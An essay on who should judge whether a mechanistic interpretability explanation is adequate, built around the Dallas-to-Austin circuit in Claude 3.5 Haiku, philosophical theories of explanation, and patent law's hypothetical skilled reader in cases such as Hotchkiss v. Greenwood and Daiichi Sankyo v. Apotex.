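# Whose understanding should count when an interpretability explanation is judged adequate: the test of patent law's skilled reader

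## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what a patent must disclose

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained artificial intelligence (AI) models compute their outputs, by examining and altering their internal parts. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a model cause a given behaviour, and how. Researchers have not agreed on who must be able to follow, check or use such an explanation before it counts as adequate. Patent law has long faced a similar question about inventors' descriptions of their inventions, and it judges them from the standpoint of a fictional reader with ordinary skill in the relevant field. Neither field has settled whether such a reader would also suit interpretability, so the argument still needs testing.

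In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. When the model receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains this as two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A schoolchild could follow that explanation, but very few people could check it, because checking takes access to the inside of the model, specialised software and practice in using it. The explanation is already a good one if the schoolchild is the right judge, but needs much more detail if the right judge is a rival research team trying to confirm it.

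### The vocabulary of an explanation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. The weights define the finished model, so anyone who has them can run it, look inside it and alter it. Other people can only send in text and read the output. But having the weights is far from understanding them. Anthropic concedes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to its research, that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

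A single artificial neuron in a model typically responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that they take to represent one concept, such as Texas or a capital city. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that researchers take to carry out one computation.

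Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original activity from those few. Finding features and guessing at their roles gives researchers a hypothesis. They test it with an intervention, in which they change or remove an internal part of the model and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

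### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the two steps in a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku that they call a replacement model, then tested the result in the real model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

A model such as Haiku has attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and layers of neurons, which process it at each position. The stand-in keeps the attention layers and replaces the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the neurons' input and predicts their output. In the cross-layer version, a feature from one layer can also contribute to the output of later layers. Training penalises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the neurons' real output, as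 well as the amount of feature activity. The transcoder for the Dallas work had 30 million features.

On a smaller 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though they had left out the prompts on which the original was most confident. To match the original's output exactly on a given prompt, they add error terms that supply whatever the features missed and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original. They acknowledge that the corrected model may still reach that output through different mechanisms.

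Next the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which most nodes are active features and each edge shows how strongly one node drives another. The value of an edge between two features is a × w, where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of its connection to the second. The input to any feature is the sum of the edges that reach it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by nine tenths and the behaviour explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

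People do the last round of simplifying, and it takes judgement. They look at the texts that activate each feature, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas is in the group "say Austin", because on this prompt its most relevant effect is to promote the word "Austin". The "Texas" group contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin.

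In the finished diagram, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas group. In parallel, features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The diagram also has a shortcut, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the authors describe two-step reasoning that coexists with something closer to recall.

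All of this is a hypothesis about the real model until someone intervenes on that model. Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed the groups one at a time. When they suppressed "Dallas", the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed "say a capital", it output words that were not capitals. The researchers then ran a matching prompt about the state containing Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 98%, to "Sacramento", with 97%. They repeated the swap with four other places.

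| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the injected features | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swap is the best evidence here, because exchanging Texas for California should have made little difference if the model had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The larger doses in the last three rows are a mild warning, and the authors suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into this circuit. They also point out that their method of intervention guarantees some agreement between graph and experiment, so changes in the model's output are the most important check.

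A later LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, raises a different worry. In a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the actual sequence of steps. The evidence for the same fault in real language models is preliminary. If it does occur in Haiku, it would tend to hide a Texas step rather than invent one, so the main finding looks fairly reliable. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin looks less reliable, because this fault would produce spurious shortcuts.

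The claim is that on this prompt the real model has internal activity that stands for Texas, and that this activity helps cause the answer. This is not meant to be the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and they offer their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, without guaranteeing that they hold in others. Anthropic also estimated that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

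### What a patent gives and what it asks

The public offers inventors patents in return for disclosing their inventions. In *Bonito Boats* (1989), the US Supreme Court called this system a "carefully crafted bargain". An inventor can instead keep an invention secret and profit from it for as long as the secret holds.

A US patent lets its owner exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, normally until 20 years after the application (govinfo, *§ 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*). In exchange, the inventor explains the invention to the public. *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?* (Burk and Lemley, 2001) gives this disclosure two purposes. It lets competitors use the invention once the patent has expired, and until then it lets others learn from the invention, either to design around it or to improve on it.

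A patent's specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. The patent claims, numbered sentences at the end, define what the owner may stop others from doing. A specification might describe one brass hinge, with drawings and dimensions, while the patent claim covers any hinge with the same arrangement of parts, in any metal. The statute treats the patent claims as the closing part of the specification, but when Congress rewrote the law in 1952, it gave them a separate paragraph to emphasise the distinction between claim and description.

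Subsection (a) of govinfo's *§ 112. Specification* requires a description of the invention, and of how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms". The description must be full and clear enough "to enable any person skilled in the art", meaning the technical field, to make and use the invention. Words are not always enough, and under section 114 the head of the patent office may ask for a physical model, or for specimens of a substance "for the purpose of inspection or experiment".

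Patent law also uses this reader to decide what deserves a patent at all. Under govinfo's *§ 103. Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious, given what was already known, "to a person having ordinary skill in the art". Courts and the patent office had rejected inventions on similar grounds since at least 1850, but the test was not stated explicitly in statute until the 1952 act. It does not matter whether the inventor got there through long toil or a flash of genius.

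### A written account and its reader

Patents and interpretability explanations are both published written accounts of how a thing works, and other people have to decide whether they are good enough. The patent statute ties that decision to a reader with a certain level of skill. The counterpart in interpretability would be a skilled reader with stated knowledge, tools, access and time. This is a proposal by analogy, since nothing in patent law covers explanations of AI models.

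The choice of reader changes the standard. Burk and Lemley explain that in patent law, the more skill people in a field have, the less an inventor must disclose, and the harder it is to show that an invention was not obvious. They found that the US appeals court for patent cases had let software inventors omit their source code, on the view that a skilled programmer could write it from a description of what the program does. In biotechnology, the same court demanded much fuller disclosure under the same statute. They attributed the difference to the court's picture of the skilled reader, which they thought was out of date in both fields.

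The usefulness of the Dallas finding likewise depends on who reads it. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team can follow the instruction "Suppress the Texas features", but to somebody who has neither the weights nor the transcoder, it only describes what other people did. Lindsey and colleagues in effect wrote for at least two kinds of reader. They provided simplified diagrams so that nobody needs the interactive graphs to read the paper, but also published the graphs, with a warning that the interface takes time to master.

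The field's own definitions leave open whose understanding counts. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They do not specify who must have that ability. Choosing a reader would not settle whether an explanation is true, however. Unlike a patent, which describes something its inventor devised, a mechanistic explanation describes something that came out of training, and it can be perfectly clear to its reader yet false of the model.

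## Whether an explanation can be adequate without a reader who understands it

An explanation that is false of the model fails however clear it is, but it is less obvious that a true explanation fails if nobody understands it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of who reads it. Intelligibility depends on whether a particular reader can follow the explanation and reason with it. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much intelligibility matters. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who did much to define scientific explanation, considered understanding a psychological by-product of science and of no concern to philosophers. Some later philosophers treated understanding as central.

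The disagreement leads to two views of adequacy. On the ontic view, an explanation is adequate if it correctly describes what produces the behaviour. On the pragmatic view, it must also be useful to someone who wants to know something.

### The ontic view

The most exact version of the ontic view for AI models draws on Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The argument runs as follows:

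1. A network that copes well with new inputs has learned some internal structure in training, and this structure produces its outputs.
2. There is an ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation.
3. A researcher's explanation can match the ur-explanation more or less closely.
4. How closely it matches depends on the explanation, the model and the inputs, and on nothing about the reader.
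5. So an explanation can be adequate without a reader who understands it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not draw that conclusion themselves. They hold that the best explanation varies with the interpreter's concepts and aims. But their definition of faithfulness gives the ontic view what it needs. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that, at each layer i, the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives closely match the intermediate activations xᵢ of M, for inputs in D. (Activations are the numbers that a layer passes on as the model processes an input, and D is the range of inputs under study.)

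An explanation has to match the steps inside the model. One could explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the capital by saying that the model looks up "Austin" whenever "Dallas" appears in the prompt. That account predicts the right output, so it is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally faithful. But if the model gets from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step that represents Texas, the account is not explanatorily faithful, because it omits that step.

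They define mechanistic interpretability similarly, as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, and none of these conditions refers to a reader. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and leaves out the surrounding product, including its prompts and tools. An ontic explanation refers only to real entities, which rules out explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed it. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms names real things but gives no such chain. A falsifiable explanation is one that a test could show to be wrong.

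The case for an ur-explanation adapts an old argument for believing in electrons. Physics predicts so well that its success would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. Neural networks also predict well on new inputs, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that their internal representations correspond to something real. They then apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If it predicts the activations at each layer and holds up under intervention, it is probably close to the mechanism. This is decent evidence that there is structure to find, but much weaker evidence for their further claim that only one description of that structure is correct.

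Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one result. Similarly, biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. A defender of the ontic view can accept this, since several descriptions could each match the model at their own level of detail, but someone then has to choose the level.

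Somebody also has to decide what "closely" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a closer match than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. These choices reflect what people want, but once somebody has made them, whether an explanation meets the standard is a fact about the explanation and the model.

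### The pragmatic view

The pragmatic view starts from the asker:

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question.
2. The same words can express different why-questions, depending on who asks and what they already accept.
3. An answer is good only in relation to the question that somebody asked.
4. So whether an explanation is adequate depends partly on the person who wants it.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. Pₖ is the topic, the fact the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. The right answer depends on the contrast class. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. They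 may instead want to know why he didn't refuse it, which calls for his motives. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be a request for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

The question of why Haiku answered "Austin" also has three answers that could all be true, and the best one depends on what the reader wants to know. If the reader wants to know why it didn't answer "Sacramento", the explanation should mention the Texas features. If the reader wants to know why it named a capital rather than some other kind of word, the better answer is the group of features that promotes capitals. A reader who wants to know how the model came to work this way would need to hear about its training data.

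Van Fraassen judges an answer against K, the body of theory and fact that people in the context accept, which "depends on who the questioner and audience are". He asks how probable the answer is given K, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer does better or makes it irrelevant. He said he was less confident in this part of the theory than in his analysis of questions. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon later objected that his analysis of questions put no proper limit on the relevance relation, R, so an odd enough choice of R could make almost anything relevant.

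In *The Nature of Explanation* (1986), Achinstein describes explaining as something a person does to make a matter understandable to somebody. He treats an explanation as the product of that act, and holds that one cannot understand or evaluate the product without referring to the act. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) says that an explanation is the correct answer to a question on a non-pragmatic theory, and a good answer for an explainer to give to an audience on a pragmatic one. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* replies that Achinstein's analysis leaves Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanations intact. That seems right, since some of what makes an explanation good has nothing to do with the audience, even though people can explain things to one another for many purposes.

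Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks tied understanding to skill, in an account that *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* describes as both contextual and pragmatic. They hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. People with different training can therefore disagree about whether the same theory is intelligible, and each group can be right about itself. A reader who understands the Dallas circuit in this sense could predict, before anyone runs the model, that replacing the Texas features with Georgia ones should produce "Atlanta".

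Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies some of these ideas to AI. He follows de Regt and Dieks in treating the ability to think through what-if questions as a sign of understanding. But he rejects the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein because he thinks they leave explanation without any objectivity. He holds that a simplified model meant to help people understand an opaque one must fit the original well enough, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to the intended user. Users differ in background knowledge, expertise and available time. He thought the field had entirely neglected time, and found that no method in a large survey came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand the result.

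Mechanistic interpretability also needs readers who understand its explanations, although its researchers do not write for patients or loan applicants. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for theorists from explanations for various non-specialist audiences, and they put mechanistic interpretability with the theorists. These readers' training and tools are easy to overlook because the people writing the explanations usually have the same ones. Kästner and Crook (2024) similarly write in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that most work on explainable AI offers particular people explanations for particular contexts, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to discover how a trained system is organised as a whole. But they define a system's opacity relative to an agent's interests and knowledge, so their research programme also needs somebody for whom the system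 becomes less opaque.

### A full printout of the weights

Printing every weight in a billion-weight model would take two million pages at 500 numbers a page. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss something similar, which they call the straightforward explanation. It is a complete trace of the network's computation on one input. If the network f turns the input x into the output y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Because the trace contains the model's own activations, it matches them perfectly.

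The ontic view then seems to count the trace as adequate, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such traces neither concise nor illuminating. A defender of the view can reply that the trace is at the wrong level, because it lists multiplications, whereas a mechanistic explanation should describe an algorithm and the features it works on. This reply is partly fair, but the definition of faithfulness, taken literally, only compares activations.

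A defender of the ontic view could also try to exclude the printout by requiring an explanation to be short, since anyone can measure length without consulting a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a human-understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. But they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand, so they count as explanations only those compressions that "facilitate the understanding of phenomena". That test seems hard to apply without saying whose understanding is meant.

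The printout is also a problem for van Fraassen. He gives an answer the highest marks for favouring the topic if, together with the relevant background theory, it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. A complete trace, together with the rules of arithmetic, does imply that the model's top answer is "Austin" and not "Sacramento". He could reply that someone who asks which concepts led to "Austin" is using a relevance relation that excludes multiplications. De Regt's criterion excludes the printout more directly, since nobody can see what follows from two million pages of numbers without doing the calculations. Excluding the printout in every context therefore requires some account of what readers can do, in addition to a theory of questions.

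### A clear story that is false of the model

CLIP is a model trained to predict which text goes with an image. Kästner and Crook describe how a written label could fool it, so that it classified an apple with the word "phone" stuck to it as a phone. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An explanation that CLIP recognises apples purely by shape and colour would be easy to follow and would fit ordinary photographs, but it would not account for this mistake. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

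On the ontic view, the story about shape and colour fails because it leaves out part of the mechanism and includes the false claim that this part does not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast faithful explanations with "just-so stories" that give people only the illusion of understanding.

The pragmatic view has more trouble with this case, because the story may satisfy its audience completely. Van Fraassen can reply that anyone who gives an answer claims it is true, so this one is mistaken. But his way of grading answers depends on K, and people who had never seen a labelled apple could reasonably grade the story highly. When they learn about the labels, K changes and the grade falls. Yet the model had this weakness all along, and it would have mattered at the airport whether or not anyone knew about it.

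Páez is the most willing to relax the demand for truth. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a man who believes that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard says the man does not understand why his house burned down, and concludes that this kind of understanding requires truth. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. Newtonian physics is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Similarly, a subway map distorts distances but still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

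These examples make a good case for simplification, but they give little support to the story about CLIP. The errors in Newtonian physics are too small to matter when building a bridge, whereas the story leads people to believe that writing has no influence and so to expect the wrong behaviour. This makes it much closer to the case of the vandals. Páez would presumably agree, because he wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible and completely open about their limits.

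He also had a more sweeping reason for giving up on truth. He believed that nobody could trace a deep network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. That now looks too pessimistic, because researchers traced a good part of such a path for one prompt in the experiments on Haiku.

### A correct account that only its author can follow

A researcher might work out a circuit correctly but describe it in concepts and notation that no colleague can understand. On the ontic view, the account is adequate because it matches the model. If colleagues complain, a defender of this view could use Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between concepts that are "human-understandable" and concepts that humans already understand. The defender could argue that the account is evidently understandable, since the researcher is human and understands it, and that the colleagues need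 more time or a better teacher.

This reply depends on a generous view of what people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand everything important about the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other aids. They do not argue for the conjecture and leave others to prove or refute it. Even if it is true, it does not show that a colleague could understand an explanation in a week.

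On the pragmatic view, the account does have a reader, because its author counts as one. It may be an excellent answer to the researcher's question if they wanted only to satisfy their own curiosity, but it has failed to explain the circuit to colleagues. Páez thinks that AI researchers often make explanations for themselves instead of the people meant to use them, a habit that Tim Miller and colleagues have called "the inmates running the asylum". But he also notes that scientists expect novices to become experts, whereas nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. A difficult account may therefore be acceptable for theorists, who can train until they understand it, but useless to the doctor.

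The falsifiability requirement makes this case harder for the ontic view than it first appears. To test an explanation, somebody has to work out what it predicts and recognise when the prediction fails. If only the author can do that, nobody else can catch the author's mistakes. A test only reveals that an account was already true, as a defender of the ontic view will point out, but a journal or a regulator has to decide which accounts to accept before it knows which are true.

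### Faithfulness and a named reader

These cases show that an explanation must be faithful to be adequate. The story about CLIP would be inadequate even if it satisfied every reader. Once people have chosen the inputs, the level of detail and the required precision, an explanation is equally faithful whether a novice or an expert reads it. Its intelligibility does depend on the reader, so calling an explanation intelligible is incomplete unless one specifies who the reader is, what they know, which tools they have and how long they may take. None of these philosophers combines faithfulness and intelligibility in quite this way, though Páez comes close by requiring both fit and comprehensibility.

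*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) would reject even the part about faithfulness. It argues that the objects of explanation arise in people's interaction with a system rather than existing "fully formed inside the model". If so, an explanation might have nothing fixed to match. This is hard to reconcile with the intervention experiments. Researchers could have labeled or grouped the "Texas" features differently, but swapping those same features for the California ones would still have changed Haiku's answer.

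A defender of the ontic view could accept that intelligibility varies with the reader and still deny that it affects adequacy. If students cannot follow a correct account of the heart, the defender would say, they need a better textbook, but the account is no worse. It would also be strange if an explanation that nobody could follow in 2026 became adequate ten years later only because readers had improved, while the explanation and the model stayed the same.

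Pragmatists reply that people need explanations by a certain date and for particular purposes, such as repairing a model or deciding whether to release it. An explanation that nobody can use by then is not adequate for that purpose, even if it becomes adequate later. The defender may prefer to call an explanation "adequate" when it matches the model, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to accept one that none of its staff can follow.

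## The person skilled in the art

If a regulator judged explanations by what its own staff could follow, its standard would change as its staff changed. Courts and patent offices avoid this problem by judging inventions from the standpoint of a hypothetical skilled person. The USPTO's *Level of Ordinary Skill in the Art* (2022), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, says this person is presumed to have known the relevant art at the relevant time. For obviousness, that time is now just before the effective filing date, usually the date of the first application.

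The skilled person has read everything in the field but is only ordinarily good at the work, a combination no real person has. A chemist who had read every paper and patent in her field would be extraordinary, since ordinary chemists have read only a small fraction of them. Eisenberg (2004), in *Obvious to Whom?*, quotes a 1966 decision in which the court pictured the inventor working in his shop with the earlier documents hanging on the walls around him.

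The skilled person's odd combination of presumed knowledge and limited skill makes sense as a compromise. Without the presumption of knowledge, the public could lose the free use of something already in print because the experts in one lawsuit had missed it. The limit on skill is needed because a brilliant enough reader would find almost anything obvious, and hardly anyone could get a patent if that reader set the standard.

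How much the skilled person knows also depends on how broadly a court defines the field. Burk and Lemley ask whether the art behind a DNA patent is biochemistry, molecular biology or biology in general, because the skilled person in a wider field is presumed to know more literature. Courts try to avoid this question by crediting the person with knowledge of whatever is reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor was trying to solve, but then they have to define that problem. A paper on the internals of a protein-folding model would raise the same difficulty, since it isn't clear how much biology its skilled reader should know.

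### A mechanic and a clay doorknob

The skilled person began as the "ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision that Justice Nelson delivered in February 1851. John Hotchkiss and two others had patented a clay doorknob. Metal and wooden knobs of the same form already existed, as did other clay knobs, so the only new thing was using clay for a knob of that form. The Court accepted that the result might be a better or cheaper knob, but held that the patent was void if making the knob took no more ingenuity and skill than such a mechanic had. The jury had to decide whether it did.

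This mechanic was much closer to a real person than the modern skilled person. Jurors could picture a competent maker of doorknobs, and some may have known one. According to a note in the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of the case, which cites another decision, the mechanic must be able to make the article from his own ordinary knowledge, without anybody's suggestion. Courts later treated him as knowing a whole technical literature.

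### How a court fixes the level of skill

The USPTO manual takes its list of factors from *In re GPAC*, a 1995 decision of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. A court or examiner may consider:

- the type of problems that people meet in the field
- earlier solutions to those problems
- how rapidly innovations arrive
- how sophisticated the technology is
- how much education active workers in the field have

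Some factors may be missing in a given case, one may outweigh all the others, and no formula exists for combining them. Meara (2002) complained in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?* that the Federal Circuit had given remarkably little guidance on how to use them.

The skilled person is usually described by education and experience, as in a job advertisement. In the case that led to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Delta Resins & Refractories, Inc.* (1985), the trial court set the level at a bachelor's degree in chemistry and several years' experience with phenolic and urethane chemistry. The level has to suit the field. In a decision archived by IP Mall, a patent office board rejected an examiner's assertion that ordinary skill meant, by definition, an engineer or scientist of doctorate level.

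The factors apply fairly well to the Dallas finding. The problem was finding which features cause a given output, and earlier solutions included sparse autoencoders and interventions. The technology is sophisticated and changes quickly, so the description of the reader would need a date. Education is harder to settle, because someone would have to find out who does this work and how they were trained. The list also omits access to equipment, which matters much more when only people with the model's weights can check an explanation.

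In court, a challenger must prove that a patent is obvious by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard for a civil case. The trial court in *Ashland Oil* recognised that the patent owner must answer a strong enough opening case with evidence, but that the burden of persuasion stays with the challenger. A patent examiner needs only a preponderance of the evidence to reject an application, according to a USPTO document on the burden of proof.

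The two sides want different readers. *Graham Factor (3)*, a treatise chapter on the level of skill, notes that the challenger typically tries to raise the level. Sometimes nobody sets a level. NAPP, an association of patent practitioners, tells applicants that most obviousness rejections don't specify one. Its members have an interest in making rejections harder, but Eisenberg also found that courts had treated missing findings on skill as harmless.

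In the Federal Circuit's *The Standard Oil Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1985), Judge Giles Rich wrote that courts should not judge the skill in a field by what inventors would have known or done. The person of ordinary skill, he wrote, follows the conventional wisdom of the field and "is not one who undertakes to innovate", whether through patient, expensive research or through extraordinary insight. The patent in that case covered a way of making the chemical acrylamide with a copper catalyst, and the court still held the disputed claim obvious, as the Federal Circuit's *The Dow Chemical Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1987) recounts.

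European appeal boards have applied a similar standard. The European Patent Office's *Definition of the person skilled in the art*, a summary of its biotechnology case law, reports that one board declined to define the skilled genetic engineer of 1978 as a Nobel prize winner, although several scientists in the field won the prize. Another board held that the skilled person works at a practical level and is not expected to solve technical problems through scientific research.

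### Ear drops for a family doctor or a specialist

The drug company Daiichi had a patent on treating ear infections by putting the antibiotic ofloxacin directly into the ear. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version and argued that the patent was invalid. In 1986 a doctor named Ganz had reported treating ear infections with drops of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic from the same family. He saw no side effects, which was important because antibiotics in the ear can damage hearing. But he advised that only ear specialists should use such drugs, and only in difficult cases.

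The trial court decided that the skilled person was a paediatrician or general practitioner, since those doctors usually see ear infections first. It set the Ganz article aside as advice for specialists and upheld the patent. On appeal, Judge Archer held in *Daiichi Sankyo v Apotex* (2007) that the skilled person was instead somebody who develops drugs and treatments for the ear, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation. A family doctor could prescribe the drops but would not have the training to develop them, and most of the patent's description was about tests on guinea pigs. The Ganz article made the invention obvious to a reader with the right training, so Daiichi lost.

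Both courts had the same evidence. Daiichi's expert had testified that the article disclosed nothing relevant, mainly because Ganz was writing for a highly specialised physician. Once the skilled person was taken to be that kind of physician, Daiichi had little left except an unsupported statement that one antibiotic's safety is no evidence of another's.

Archer's choice of reader seems right, but he based it partly on the inventors' professions, which is in tension with *Standard Oil*. The inventors were a professor of ear, nose and throat medicine, a manager of clinical development and a research scientist. The two decisions are compatible if an inventor's profession is evidence of the invention's field but not of the ordinary level of skill in that field. Archer used an older list of six factors, which includes the inventor's education. The Federal Circuit reissued the decision as a precedent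 that September. Dailey (2007), in *Daiichi Sankyo Co. v. Apotex, Inc. (Fed. Cir. 2007) (reissued as precedential)*, remarked that month that the case law still gave little guidance.

### Why a patent owner cannot simply ask for a better reader

Daiichi wanted a less skilled reader because the dispute was about obviousness, and a highly skilled reader could have filled in the steps between the prior art and the invention. In a dispute about disclosure, a patent owner wants a highly skilled reader, who can fill in steps that the patent leaves out.

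Burk and Lemley illustrate this double effect with decisions on software and biotechnology, as the law stood in 2001. The Federal Circuit was lenient about source code because it thought, as it said in a 1990 case about data-entry terminals, that turning a complete idea into code was "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". The same view worked against Lockwood, a patent owner who had sued American Airlines. The airline's earlier system had been in public use, although the airline kept its workings secret. Lockwood argued that the public information about the system was too vague for anyone to build it from. The court replied that Lockwood's patent was no more detailed, and held the patent obvious.

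The biotechnology cases went the other way. In *In re Bell* (1993), earlier publications gave the amino acid sequence of a human protein and a method for finding its gene. DNA can encode most amino acids in more than one way, and these alternatives multiply along the protein, so about 10³⁶ DNA sequences could have coded for this one. The court held that the actual sequence was not obvious, even though a routine search might find it. But in *Lilly* (1997), a patent owner disclosed the DNA for rat insulin and claimed the DNA for insulin in mammals generally, and the court held that disclosing the DNA of one species was not enough to support that claim.

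Burk and Lemley expected this to produce a few broad software patents and many narrow patents on DNA, which they thought might be exactly backwards for the two industries. They thought the standard itself was sound and blamed the court's understanding of the two fields. Programs can take years to write and often don't work at first, whereas laboratories had largely automated the search for related genes.

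They had several explanations for such mistakes. Few judges have a scientific background, and a trial judge might hear one patent case every few years. On average, more than twelve years passed between an application and a final judgment, so a court had to learn the science and its history. Hindsight makes past inventions look easier than they were. Courts also tend to reuse earlier findings about skill. In 1995 the Federal Circuit relied on *Bell* in another DNA case without asking how far the field had advanced.

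This account fits the software cases better than the biotechnology ones. Burk and Lemley admit that after 1991 the court seemed indifferent to how reliably researchers could find a gene, and asked instead whether anyone could have predicted its exact structure. That looks more like a special rule for DNA than a low opinion of biologists. Their warning about old findings is still sound, and it would apply more strongly to interpretability, where a description of the ordinary researcher could be out of date within a year or two, or even sooner if the skilled person also had AI tools, as some people propose.

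### Whether both tests need the same reader

The double effect restrains patent owners only if the same reader applies both tests. Burk and Lemley point out that this is not guaranteed even in the United States, where courts treat the skilled person as a rather unimaginative problem solver when they consider obviousness and as a user of the technology when they consider disclosure. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal went further and held that the two readers could have different professions.

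In Europe, the skilled person may be a team. English judges have accepted this in cases about disclosure since at least 1917, when the House of Lords read a patent on lamp filaments as addressed partly to chemists and partly to skilled workmen. Boards at the European Patent Office have reasoned that a semiconductor expert with a plasma problem would consult a plasma specialist, and that an electronics engineer might consult a programmer.

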